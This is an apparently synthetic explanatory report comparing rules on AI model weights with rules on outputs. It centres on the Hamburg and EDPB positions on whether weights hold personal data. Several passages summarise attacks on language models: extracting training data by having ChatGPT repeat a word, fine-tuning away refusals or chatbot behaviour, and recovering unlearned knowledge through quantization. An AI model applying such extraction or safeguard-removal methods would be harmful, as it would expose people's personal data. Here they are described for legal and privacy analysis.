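# Regulating AI model weights versus regulating AI outputs across jurisdictions

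## Model weights, AI systems and outputs

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. The output can be text, an image, computer code, or an action such as sending an email. A developer keeps the weights in a file, which people can copy, sell, steal, publish or alter, whereas an output exists only once someone runs the model. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States, Britain and China have written rules for both weights and outputs, and for the companies that train models. The choice between regulating weights and regulating outputs matters most when a developer publishes its weights and other people modify them.

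### How training produces weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units, or nodes. Each connection between two nodes has a strength, and that number is a weight. A node multiplies each incoming number x by the weight w of the connection it arrived through, adds the results and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

node output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

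A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

No engineer writes the weights by hand. They start out as random values, and training software corrects them. It gives the model a passage of text, compares the predicted next token with the real one and computes an error, L. Then it moves each weight a small step, of size η, in the direction that lowers the error:

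new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the weight w changes. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights come to encode patterns of grammar, fact and style, but nobody can open the file and read those patterns as sentences.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with expert advisers from more than 30 countries, describes two stages of training. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a base model. Post-training then refines that model, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing model costs a small fraction of what it cost to build. Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests,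 but anyone else who holds the weights can fine-tune it too, for beneficial or harmful purposes.

Many laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for how capable the model is. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token of training text. A model with 27 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning all of its weights on another 100 million tokens would add a hundred-thousandth of that.

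### From model to system

People cannot use model weights on their own. An AI system combines a model with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface, filters and search tools. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and content checks. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) quotes the Act's statement that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

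In a typical hosted system, the interface receives the user's text, an input filter checks it for forbidden subjects, the model computes a reply, and an output filter checks that reply before the user sees it. The operator may also keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Some safeguards against harmful use, such as a learned tendency to refuse, are in the weights. The filters and monitoring are separate software on the operator's machines, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

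### The life of a model

The Chinese company Alibaba released the language model Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article about a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, no earlier model had gained popularity on the site so quickly. The "27B" stands for 27 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, they take up about 54 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

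While such a model is in training, only the developer controls the weights, although they may be stored on a cloud company's computers. The developer can then give copies to chosen partners, such as a hosting company or an outside evaluator. Publication is a much bigger step. Once Alibaba had uploaded the file, everyone who downloaded it had a complete working copy.

Some of those people modify the models they download. They fine-tune a model on legal or medical texts, or round its weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller machine, and many upload the result as a new model. Such a change by someone other than the original developer is called a downstream modification. Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网. New ones appeared at roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's own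 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research.

To run the model, someone loads the weights onto a suitable computer and supplies an interface. That could be Alibaba, a hosting company in another country, a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own servers, or one person with a good laptop. The model produces output only at this point, and Alibaba may never learn of it.

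Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, under a licence that may limit use. The weights of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer or its chosen partners, and everyone else uses the model through a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues distinguish closed models that users can reach only through one application, others that programmers can build into their own software, and others that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service without receiving the weights. Open-weight is a looser term than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

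| Stage | Who holds closed weights | Who holds open weights | What a law can attach to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer | Training above a compute threshold; use of certain data |
| Storage | Developer and its cloud host | The same, until release | Security of the file; the data it retains |
| Transfer | Chosen partners | Chosen partners, until release | An export licence |
| Publication | Does not occur | Hosting sites and every downloader | A ban on release, or tests before it |
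| Modification | Developer, even when customers order the change | Anyone with a copy | Duties on the modifier |
| Operation | Developer or partner | Anyone with a copy and a computer | Permission to offer a service; filters and monitoring |
| Output | Developer or partner; the user gets only the output | Whoever ran the model; others may get only the output | Bans on certain content; labels |

### Rules on weights, outputs and developers

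A weight-based rule is a legal duty or ban that arises when someone makes, holds, transfers, publishes or alters weights, whatever the weights are for. A US export rule of January 2025, for example, would have required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad. Data protection law can also apply to the weights themselves because, in the EDPB's view, personal data may remain "absorbed" in them after training.

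An output-based rule applies to what a running system produces or to offering that system as a service. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are an example, since they put duties on companies that offer such services to the public. A developer duty governs the conduct of the company that trains the model. California, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

In practice, statutes mix these categories. A developer's duty often begins once training compute passes a threshold, which concerns how the weights were produced, even if the law then requires only a document or a test.

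### What changes on publication

Nobody can recall published weights. Hedlin (2026) makes this point in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writing that there is no "kill switch". Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The operator of a closed model can also fix a flaw for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

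Publishing the weights also lets whoever runs them choose the surrounding software and leave out the input and output filters. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights remain in the published file, but further fine-tuning can undo them. How much effort that takes depends on how the developer trained them in. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to cover malicious fine-tuning, though it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate its effects rigorously.

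With a closed-weight model, a known company sees the requests and can block them, so it is clear who must comply with an output-based rule. An open-weight model may have thousands of operators, many of them private. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies such a model to do harm. A weight-based rule that applies before publication reaches the developer while it still controls the copies. But such a rule must rely on a forecast of what others will do, and it stops harmless uses along with harmful ones.

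Open weights have many harmless uses. They let researchers test a model for flaws, small firms adapt it to a neglected language, and users keep sensitive data on their own systems. Closing weights also carries dangers, and the *Singapore Consensus* names obstruction of open science and concentration of power. Closed weights can still be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, rejects a simple choice between open and closed models but maintains that existing regulations cannot contain the risks of models already released.

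### Who makes and uses open-weight models in late 2026

No single figure covers the whole market for AI models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from dozens of companies, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 31% about a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. On a similar service from the software company Vercel, the open-weight share was 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The share is lower among businesses in an index by the data company Databricks, where it rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% by November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). Routing services probably attract developers who compare prices,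 which would raise their figures, but such counts miss everyone who runs a model on their own machine.

Most of these models come from China. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and found that Chinese ones had been downloaded 1.15 billion times by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on a Chinese model. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that download counts are a rough measure, because automated software repeatedly fetches the same small model, while a company that serves a large model to many customers may download it only once. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were also adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*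 (2026), which also uses Hugging Face data. New releases by Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection in the autumn have begun to change this.

凤凰网 reports that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to five months on some benchmarks and by much more on others. On one test of scientific work, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

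### Five standards for comparing the rules

One standard for comparing rules that apply at such different points is whether they act before harm occurs. A duty to test a model before publication does, while a criminal offence of making a certain kind of image mostly works afterwards, apart from any deterrent effect. Acting early means acting under uncertainty, because the regulator has to estimate how much a release would add to the risk from models already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues call this added risk the marginal risk and warn that a series of releases, each acceptable by that measure, can add up to a large increase.

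Enforcing a rule also requires someone who can be held responsible for a breach. An anonymous user who runs a model at home may be harder to find than a company with an office and a bank account. If a duty applies to one developer's model, it may lapse or pass to someone unaware of it once somebody fine-tunes the weights and uploads them under a new name. A ban on a type of output applies regardless of which model produced it, but the authorities still have to find the user.

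A national rule on publishing model weights may bind only developers in that country. A Chinese company can train a model, an American site can host the file, and a student in Germany can download it within the hour. Rules on outputs are similarly hard to enforce when the operator's server is abroad.

The remaining standard is how much a rule burdens people who do nothing wrong. In a survey reported by Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models. A general ban on publishing model weights would eventually affect most of these developers, if only by cutting off new versions, while an offence limited to one kind of image would barely affect their work.

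## The Hamburg data protection authority's view that stored weights hold no personal data

The text that developers use to train language models contains a lot of information about real people, such as authors, politicians and members of online forums. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Storage counts as processing, so if a model's weights contain personal data, everyone who keeps a copy needs a legal basis and may have to answer requests to correct or erase that data. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the file itself.

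Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded that stored model weights hold no personal data. Each German state has such an authority, and Hamburg's supervises Meta's German office. HmbBfDI set out its reasoning in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a ten-page discussion paper published on July 15, 2024. The paper was not binding. It was meant to start a debate and to help companies and public bodies that were unsure of their duties.

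### The three theses

1. Storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model holds no personal data. An AI system that uses the model must still comply whenever it processes personal data, particularly in its output.
2. People's rights under the GDPR cannot apply to the model itself. They can demand access, correction and erasure for the inputs and outputs of an AI system.
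3. Anyone who trains a model on personal data must comply with the GDPR while doing so. A breach at that stage does not make it unlawful to use the finished model in an AI system.

These theses put duties on training and on running a system, but none on the stored weights. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, compares the model to an engine and the AI system to the vehicle built around it. In HmbBfDI's view, the risk to people comes mainly from what the system does, not from the model's existence.

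### From tokens to people

HmbBfDI first points out that the same token can appear in unrelated words. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The token "ogen" also ends "personenbezogen" ("relating to a person"), and "gel" can begin "gelb" ("yellow").

In training, the model learns which tokens tend to go together in which contexts. For example, after "Mü", "ller" may be more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe" ("effort"). HmbBfDI calls these learned relations embeddings, although engineers usually use that word only for the list of numbers that represents a single token. HmbBfDI holds that the stored weights don't contain the name Mia Müller, because training turns sentences about her into general patterns and loses the connection to her. On this view, when a chatbot names her, the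 model generates the name anew rather than looking it up.

The EU's Court of Justice has treated data including IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers, exam answers and the code that records a web user's advertising choices as personal. An IP address links online activity to someone's device, and a vehicle number leads to the car's owner. HmbBfDI concluded that all these data have a "targeted association" with a particular person. The token "Mü" has no such association, and how often "ller" follows it is a fact about language, not about one woman. If the stored numbers do not relate to anyone, it does not matter what means someone might have of identifying people from them.

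This reasoning is convincing for single tokens, which are no more personal data than a single letter in an address book, but it doesn't settle whether the weights taken together hold information about someone. A model bases each prediction on all the text so far, not just on the previous token. If it continues "Mia Müller's phone number is" with her real number, it has learned something about her and not only about German surnames. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a model that had learned nothing about hers would almost never produce it by chance. The Court's test also seems wider than HmbBfDI's reading of it. In the exam case, the judges held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person, so content can be enough even if nobody designed the data to point to anyone.

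One of HmbBfDI's own examples raises a similar doubt. Researchers at Anthropic strengthened a pattern in their model Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then kept returning to the bridge whatever users asked. HmbBfDI cites this to show that nobody can adjust particular weights without putting the whole model at risk. But the researchers had found a pattern for one specific bridge, so a model can presumably represent a specific person too.

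### Extraction as disproportionate effort

HmbBfDI knew that researchers had made models reproduce parts of their training text, including personal details, but doubted that this changed the legal position. It argued that some matches could be coincidence and that most of the others came from deliberate attacks. Under the Court's 2016 judgment on IP addresses, data count as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour.

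HmbBfDI argues that extraction attacks probably fail that test because ordinary users lack the skill and developers close the gaps that attackers find. To prove that a model has reproduced a text and not invented it, an attacker must also compare the output with the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. One research team said its attack cost only $200. HmbBfDI replied that this covered 25 million queries but not the team's expertise, time and pay, or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It added that anyone who deliberately overcomes technical protections may be committing a crime under German law.

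Later research has weakened this part of the case. Paulina Jo Pesch (2025), a law professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg, reviewed it in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to the federal data protection authority (BfDI). She writes that researchers have extracted training data from all the relevant pretrained language models, whereas HmbBfDI had referred to fine-tuned ones. She adds that chatbot users can extract such data with a prompt as simple as "Who is…". BfDI (2025) also accepts that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. Pesch agrees with HmbBfDI that effort matters, and she allows that a model could count as anonymous if identification is unlikely enough, but she does not think this describes the large general-purpose models now available to the public.

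The need to check outputs against the training data is also more of a problem for researchers than for people seeking personal data, since someone who extracts a phone number from a model can test it by calling. Under criminal law, a person who downloads open weights with the developer's permission has probably not committed an unauthorised access offence. They can also try unlimited prompts without filters.

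### The comparison with encryption

Some critics of HmbBfDI's position compared weights with encrypted data, because a file can contain information without storing it as readable text. An encrypted file, for example, still contains the original letter even though none of its sentences are legible.

HmbBfDI replied that encryption matches each element of the original with exactly one element of the coded version, so the right key restores the original in full. No key can restore all of a model's training data. This answers the claim that the weights are an encrypted copy of all the training data, but it does not show that they contain no personal data. A compressed photograph permanently loses much of its detail, yet a face in it may be perfectly recognisable. If a model has lost 99% of its training text but kept Mia Müller's address, losing the rest does not protect her privacy.

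The Swiss law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* gives a different answer. It treats the prompt as the key to personal data in a model and holds that whether someone is likely to use that key "has to be decided for each specific application". The same weights could then hold personal data for one operator and not for another. That would be awkward for developers of open-weight models, since they cannot know who will run their models or with what prompts.

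### What followed in practice

HmbBfDI's position was convenient for a company that wanted to run an open-weight model. The company could store the weights on its own server without any duty under data protection law. If the developer turned out to have used personal data without a legal basis, the developer alone was responsible, and the company could go on using the model. The company's own duties began when it ran a system, when it had to respect people's rights over inputs and outputs, apply the developer's safeguards and add its own, such as filters against extraction. If it fine-tuned the model on personal data, it needed a legal basis for that, and HmbBfDI advised it to use synthetic data where possible.

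HmbBfDI also considered someone who types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets false information. This person can ask the company for access to the data in the input and output, and can demand correction and, in some cases, erasure. They cannot demand a change to the weights, so the company has to change the system around the weights. Hamburg's city government does this with its text assistant, LLMoin. According to HmbBfDI, LLMoin sorts requests by purpose and checks them against a list of blocked entries, so the city can act on objections and on demands for correction or erasure.

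Such a filter protects a person on one system only. When a developer publishes the weights, every other operator needs its own filter, and the person would have to find and ask each one. The rules on training help little if a developer outside the EU ignores them, because companies in the EU could still use the resulting model. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) disagree with the Hamburg authority in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, arguing that people's rights extend to information embedded in the model and that researchers must consider this even when they share a model on a site such as Hugging Face.

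### The Danish authority's similar view

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, reached much the same conclusion before Hamburg did. Its October 2023 guidance for public bodies states that, as a clear starting point, an AI model is not personal data but the result of processing personal data. The authority compared a model to a statistical report that contains only conclusions and aggregate figures. It acknowledged that attackers can sometimes identify people from a model and that a successful attack may be a data breach, but it did not think this risk made the model itself personal data.

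In January 2024, Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, applied this view to the publication of weights, according to *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a memo by the Danish government's IT agency, Statens It. A group of Danish municipalities had built language models to find names, identity numbers and other confidential details in files that citizens asked to see. They had collected text from municipal websites, including the names, phone numbers and email addresses of staff and local politicians. One of the municipalities, Sønderborg, wanted to put the base model online for public download. Datatilsynet replied that data protection law did not prevent this. However, if Sønderborg learned of attacks, it should secure the model or take it offline, although that would not affect copies already downloaded.

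The comparison with a statistical report is limited because some statistics do reveal personal data. If a department has one employee, a table of average pay by department shows that person's salary. A model that has memorised a passage about one person presents the same problem.

### Whether Hamburg still holds this view

HmbBfDI no longer applies the three theses, though it describes them as replaced rather than mistaken. The change began in December 2024, when the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025) restates the theses and calls the debate closed for the time being. In the report, HmbBfDI admitted that its proposals had not always prevailed in the negotiations and complained that the EDPB's opinion had in part raised more questions about current language models than it answered.

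In May 2025, the Hamburg commissioner may have abandoned in court the view that language models are not personal data. A consumer organisation had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on Facebook and Instagram posts, and the judges heard the commissioner as Meta's local supervisor. Pesch reports the change of view in *AI hot mess*, relying on two people who attended, an independent observer and someone on the plaintiff's side. The official minutes record that the commissioner made a statement but not its content.

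Five days after the hearing, HmbBfDI told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that nobody can currently remove its influence. This does not settle whether the weights hold personal data, though it sounds like a reversal of HmbBfDI's view. A text can influence the weights without leaving anything recoverable in them.

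HmbBfDI's annual report for 2025, presented in March 2026, states more clearly that the European opinion replaces the theses and that HmbBfDI now applies it. An organisation that uses someone else's model must therefore look into whether the training was lawful, although HmbBfDI thinks this is almost impossible to prove for large language models. HmbBfDI has also begun to ask what a model's weights might reveal. When Hamburg's police planned to train video surveillance software on local footage, it considered whether anyone could work back from the model to the recordings. The Fraunhofer institute that develops the software answered that this was practically impossible.

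Most of HmbBfDI's supervision still concerns the system around the model. In an audit of LLMoin finished in October 2025, it accepted the filters and standing instructions as sufficient protection against extraction, partly because the system was for internal use by a limited group. The developer of an open-weight model could not rely on that argument.

Others in Germany have kept to the original position. In August 2025, the digital industry association BVDW (2025) cited Hamburg and Denmark to support its claim that language models do not store retrievable entries about people. In January 2026, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) reported in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that one public body had maintained in the federal authority's consultation that a language model is always anonymous.

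## The European Data Protection Board's test for personal data in weights

The EDPB, which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, rejected Hamburg's claim that a language model's weights never hold personal data. The Irish authority, which supervises many large American technology companies in Europe, had asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the EDPB said the answer depends on the model. It addressed the opinion to the national authorities, which investigate individual models.

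The EDPB considers that a model designed to reproduce personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, cannot be anonymous. Most language models are not designed for this, but personal data from their training text may still remain "absorbed" in the weights, "represented through mathematical objects". In the EDPB's view, information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. The EDPB considers what personal data someone could get out of the whole model, whereas Hamburg's data protection authority had looked for a link to a person in single tokens and the relations between them.

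### Two conditions for anonymity

To decide whether information is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, authorities consider all the means that the controller (the body that decides why and how to process personal data) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The EDPB turns this rule into two conditions, and a model must meet both:

1. The likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
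2. The likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Direct extraction means obtaining personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of the query interface. The likelihood of obtaining personal data must be insignificant for every person whose data was used in training, so a model fails the test if one woman's address can readily be obtained from it, even if it retains almost nothing about a million other people.

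The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB tells authorities to look at how the developer chose and filtered its training data, which training methods it used and how well the model withstood known attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attack tested. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

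The EDPB does not put a number on "insignificant". A measure from computer science shows why that is difficult. Suppose a model responds to a certain prompt with a person's address with probability p. The chance of seeing the address at least once in n independent attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues (2024) build on this formula in *Measuring memorization through probabilistic discoverable extraction*. If p, the chance that a single attempt produces the correct address, is one in 100,000, then 1,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing it at least once, and a million attempts are almost certain to, though the attacker must still tell it apart from the wrong addresses. The same weights could therefore pass or fail the Board's test depending on how many attempts an authority considers reasonable.

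### The harder test for open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to extract personal data as many times as they like, without a hosted service's filters. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as access through an interface. It also says authorities may require more testing for a publicly available model, on which an unknown number of people may try an unknown range of methods, than for an internal model that only employees can use.

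Direct access to the weights also lets an attacker calculate the probability the model assigns to any text without having the model generate it. If a model gives each correct digit of someone's ten-digit phone number a probability of 0.9, the whole number has a probability of about 0.35, compared with one in ten billion by chance. The attacker can compare the probabilities of thousands of candidate numbers, whereas hosted services usually reveal few or no such probabilities.

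The EDPB accepts that measures on a model's outputs may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but notes that they may do nothing against someone who extracts data directly. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely mainly on what it did before and during training. It can leave out personal data, remove duplicate passages, or use differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one piece of training text can influence the finished model. The training software caps the effect of each example on the weights and adds random noise. For two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one example, and any set S of possible finished models, the method guarantees:

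P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ eᵋ × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about that example from the weights. In September 2025, Google published VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion weights, trained with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Adding or removing one sequence could therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny δ. Google's researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and found no sign that it had memorised what followed. However, VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, and the guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in many sequences.

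VaultGemma shows that developers can publish weights with strong evidence of anonymity, but probably not yet for a leading model. The German federal data protection authority (BfDI) takes the view in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) that complete anonymisation is generally not reliably possible with so much training data. Case-by-case assessment also leaves developers unsure whether their models count as anonymous. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations had hoped for practical solutions and that the opinion only partly provides them.

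### What extraction studies have found

The EDPB cites *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which describes the $200 attack that Hamburg discounted as too laborious. The researchers began with open models whose training data were also public. They prompted each model with short snippets from Wikipedia, had it write a billion tokens, and searched the training data for identical passages of at least 50 tokens. At most about 1% of the output matched, but that included more than a million distinct passages from Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights.

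ChatGPT was harder to attack because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to converse, and the researchers had no access to its training data. They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text instead. They compared its output with text mostly from the web and found more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Much of this information was probably already public, but the GDPR also protects public personal data.

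OpenAI could block such prompts for all its users, which would stop one method of extraction but remove nothing from the weights. The team described another attack in a 2025 version of the study. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the behaviour ChatGPT had learned as a chatbot. Anyone with open weights can fine-tune a model in this way without the developer's knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also expose personal data unintentionally. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) examines how adding and removing personal details at different stages of training changes what models reproduce. Details seen late in training sometimes made it possible to extract similar ones seen earlier, which accounted for up to a third of the memorisation observed. Adding some people's details increased the memorisation of other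 people's by as much as 7.5 times. So a developer might find no leak when testing its weights before publication, but someone could later cause one by fine-tuning them on a customer list.

Other results are more reassuring. An attacker may want to know only whether a certain document was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a particular clinic. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) found that even strong attacks of this kind scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on health records tended to reveal more about a patient when the attacker already knew more. If the attacker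 needs a dozen of the patient's laboratory results to learn one more fact, the added danger is small.

In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues showed that some commercial models could reproduce long passages from well-known books. These books probably appear many times in the training data, though, while a private person's address may appear only once. Together, the studies refute the claim that weights cannot hold personal data, but they don't show that a particular model has memorised a particular person's data. The EDPB's case-by-case approach therefore fits the evidence better than a general rule that weights always or never contain personal data.

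### A hospital with an unlawfully trained model

Suppose a German hospital downloads an open-weight language model and runs it on its own servers to draft discharge letters. A year later, an authority finds that the developer had no legal basis for training on personal data because it failed the test for "legitimate interest", the basis on which developers that scrape the web often rely. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published for consultation in July, require that the developer have a genuine legitimate interest, that it need the personal data for that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned not outweigh it.

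The EDPB describes three scenarios, which lead to different results for the hospital:

| Legal position | Are there personal data in the weights? | Can the hospital go on using the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: the hospital trained the model itself | Yes | Perhaps not; an order about the training can also end the use |
| Scenario 2: another organisation trained it | Yes | Only if the hospital can justify its own processing |
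| Scenario 3: the developer anonymised it | No | Yes, if someone can prove the anonymity |
| Hamburg's former view | No, whatever the model | Yes |

Scenario 1 would not normally apply to the hospital, because it only downloaded the model. It could apply if the hospital had fine-tuned the weights on its own patient records without a legal basis. If an authority ordered the hospital to delete those records, the hospital could not keep processing any data from them that remained in the model. Even without an order, the authority would consider whether the original breach also made the later use unlawful.

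Scenario 2 fits the example best. The developer and the hospital must each show that their own processing is lawful, so the developer's breach does not automatically make the hospital's use unlawful. The authority would ask whether the hospital had checked the source of the training data and looked for findings by authorities or courts. It would expect more thorough checks if the use posed greater risks to the people in the training data. Once an authority or court has found against the developer, the hospital has to reassess its legal basis and may need to switch to another model.

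The EDPB takes into account filters or access limits that the developer built in and the later user cannot circumvent. These could help a hospital that uses a closed model through a hosted service, but if the hospital runs open weights, its own technicians can usually remove them. The hospital can add its own filters and restrict access, but this would reduce the risk only for its own copy of the file.

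In scenario 3, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the developer's breach does not affect the hospital. The hospital must still comply when it enters patients' details or stores a letter about them. Hamburg's former view led to the same practical result, but it covered every language model without requiring evidence. The EDPB does not accept a mere assertion of anonymity, and since a hospital could hardly run the necessary tests itself, it would depend on the developer's documentation.

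Nobody has fully settled when the hospital would be processing the data in the weights. Every prompt triggers a calculation with the weights, including any that encode personal data. BfDI asked in its consultation whether this counts as processing personal data even if the output contains none. If so, a doctor who asks for a summary of one patient's notes would also be processing data about many strangers, some of it possibly sensitive, and the hospital would need a legal basis for that too. If only the output counts, many of these difficulties disappear, and the law in practice comes close to Hamburg's approach. The consultation closed in August 2025, and BfDI promised to publish a report on the responses.

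### What erasure can achieve

An authority that finds a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase part of the training data. According to the EDPB, the authority may also order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if proportionate. It has to consider the harm to people, the cost and feasibility, and milder solutions such as retraining. An authority would need strong reasons to order the erasure of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

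European authorities do not appear to have ordered the erasure of a large language model. They have mostly intervened against services or the use of certain data. In January 2025, Italy's authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, but people could still download DeepSeek's open weights from other sites. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took X to court in 2024 over the use of European users' posts to train its Grok model, and ended the case when X agreed to permanently stop using certain posts. The DPC is still in talks with large technology companies about AI agents and model training, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026).

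The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models and algorithms developed with users' photos. In 2022 it imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data collected from children. Its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell third parties to delete images and the algorithms developed from them.

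The FTC wanted to stop companies from keeping the benefits of data they had obtained or used improperly, so it did not need to prove that the models still contained anyone's photograph. This makes the remedy simpler than the EDPB's test, but it worked because the companies controlled the models or knew who had copies.

An order against a developer that has published its weights does not remove the copies on other people's computers. The GDPR requires controllers to inform recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A controller that has made personal data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about a person's demand for erasure. A hosting site may be able to notify account holders, but the notice would not reach someone who got the file from a friend. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so a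 private person with a copy at home may have no duty to delete it.

An erasure order could still be worthwhile because it would remove the easiest source of the model and prevent the developer from offering it or building on it. Organisations such as the hospital would also learn of the problem and could no longer claim to be unaware of it. But people with bad intentions could keep using their copies, and authorities would have to trace each derivative separately, which is hardly feasible for a family like Qwen, with more than 170,000 derivatives.

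A developer can also try to remove particular information, a process called machine unlearning, and publish a corrected version. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several unlearning methods using news articles and books. Methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place. Rounding the weights to four bits each, which many users do to save memory, raised the figure to 83% because it largely erased the small changes that had hidden the information.

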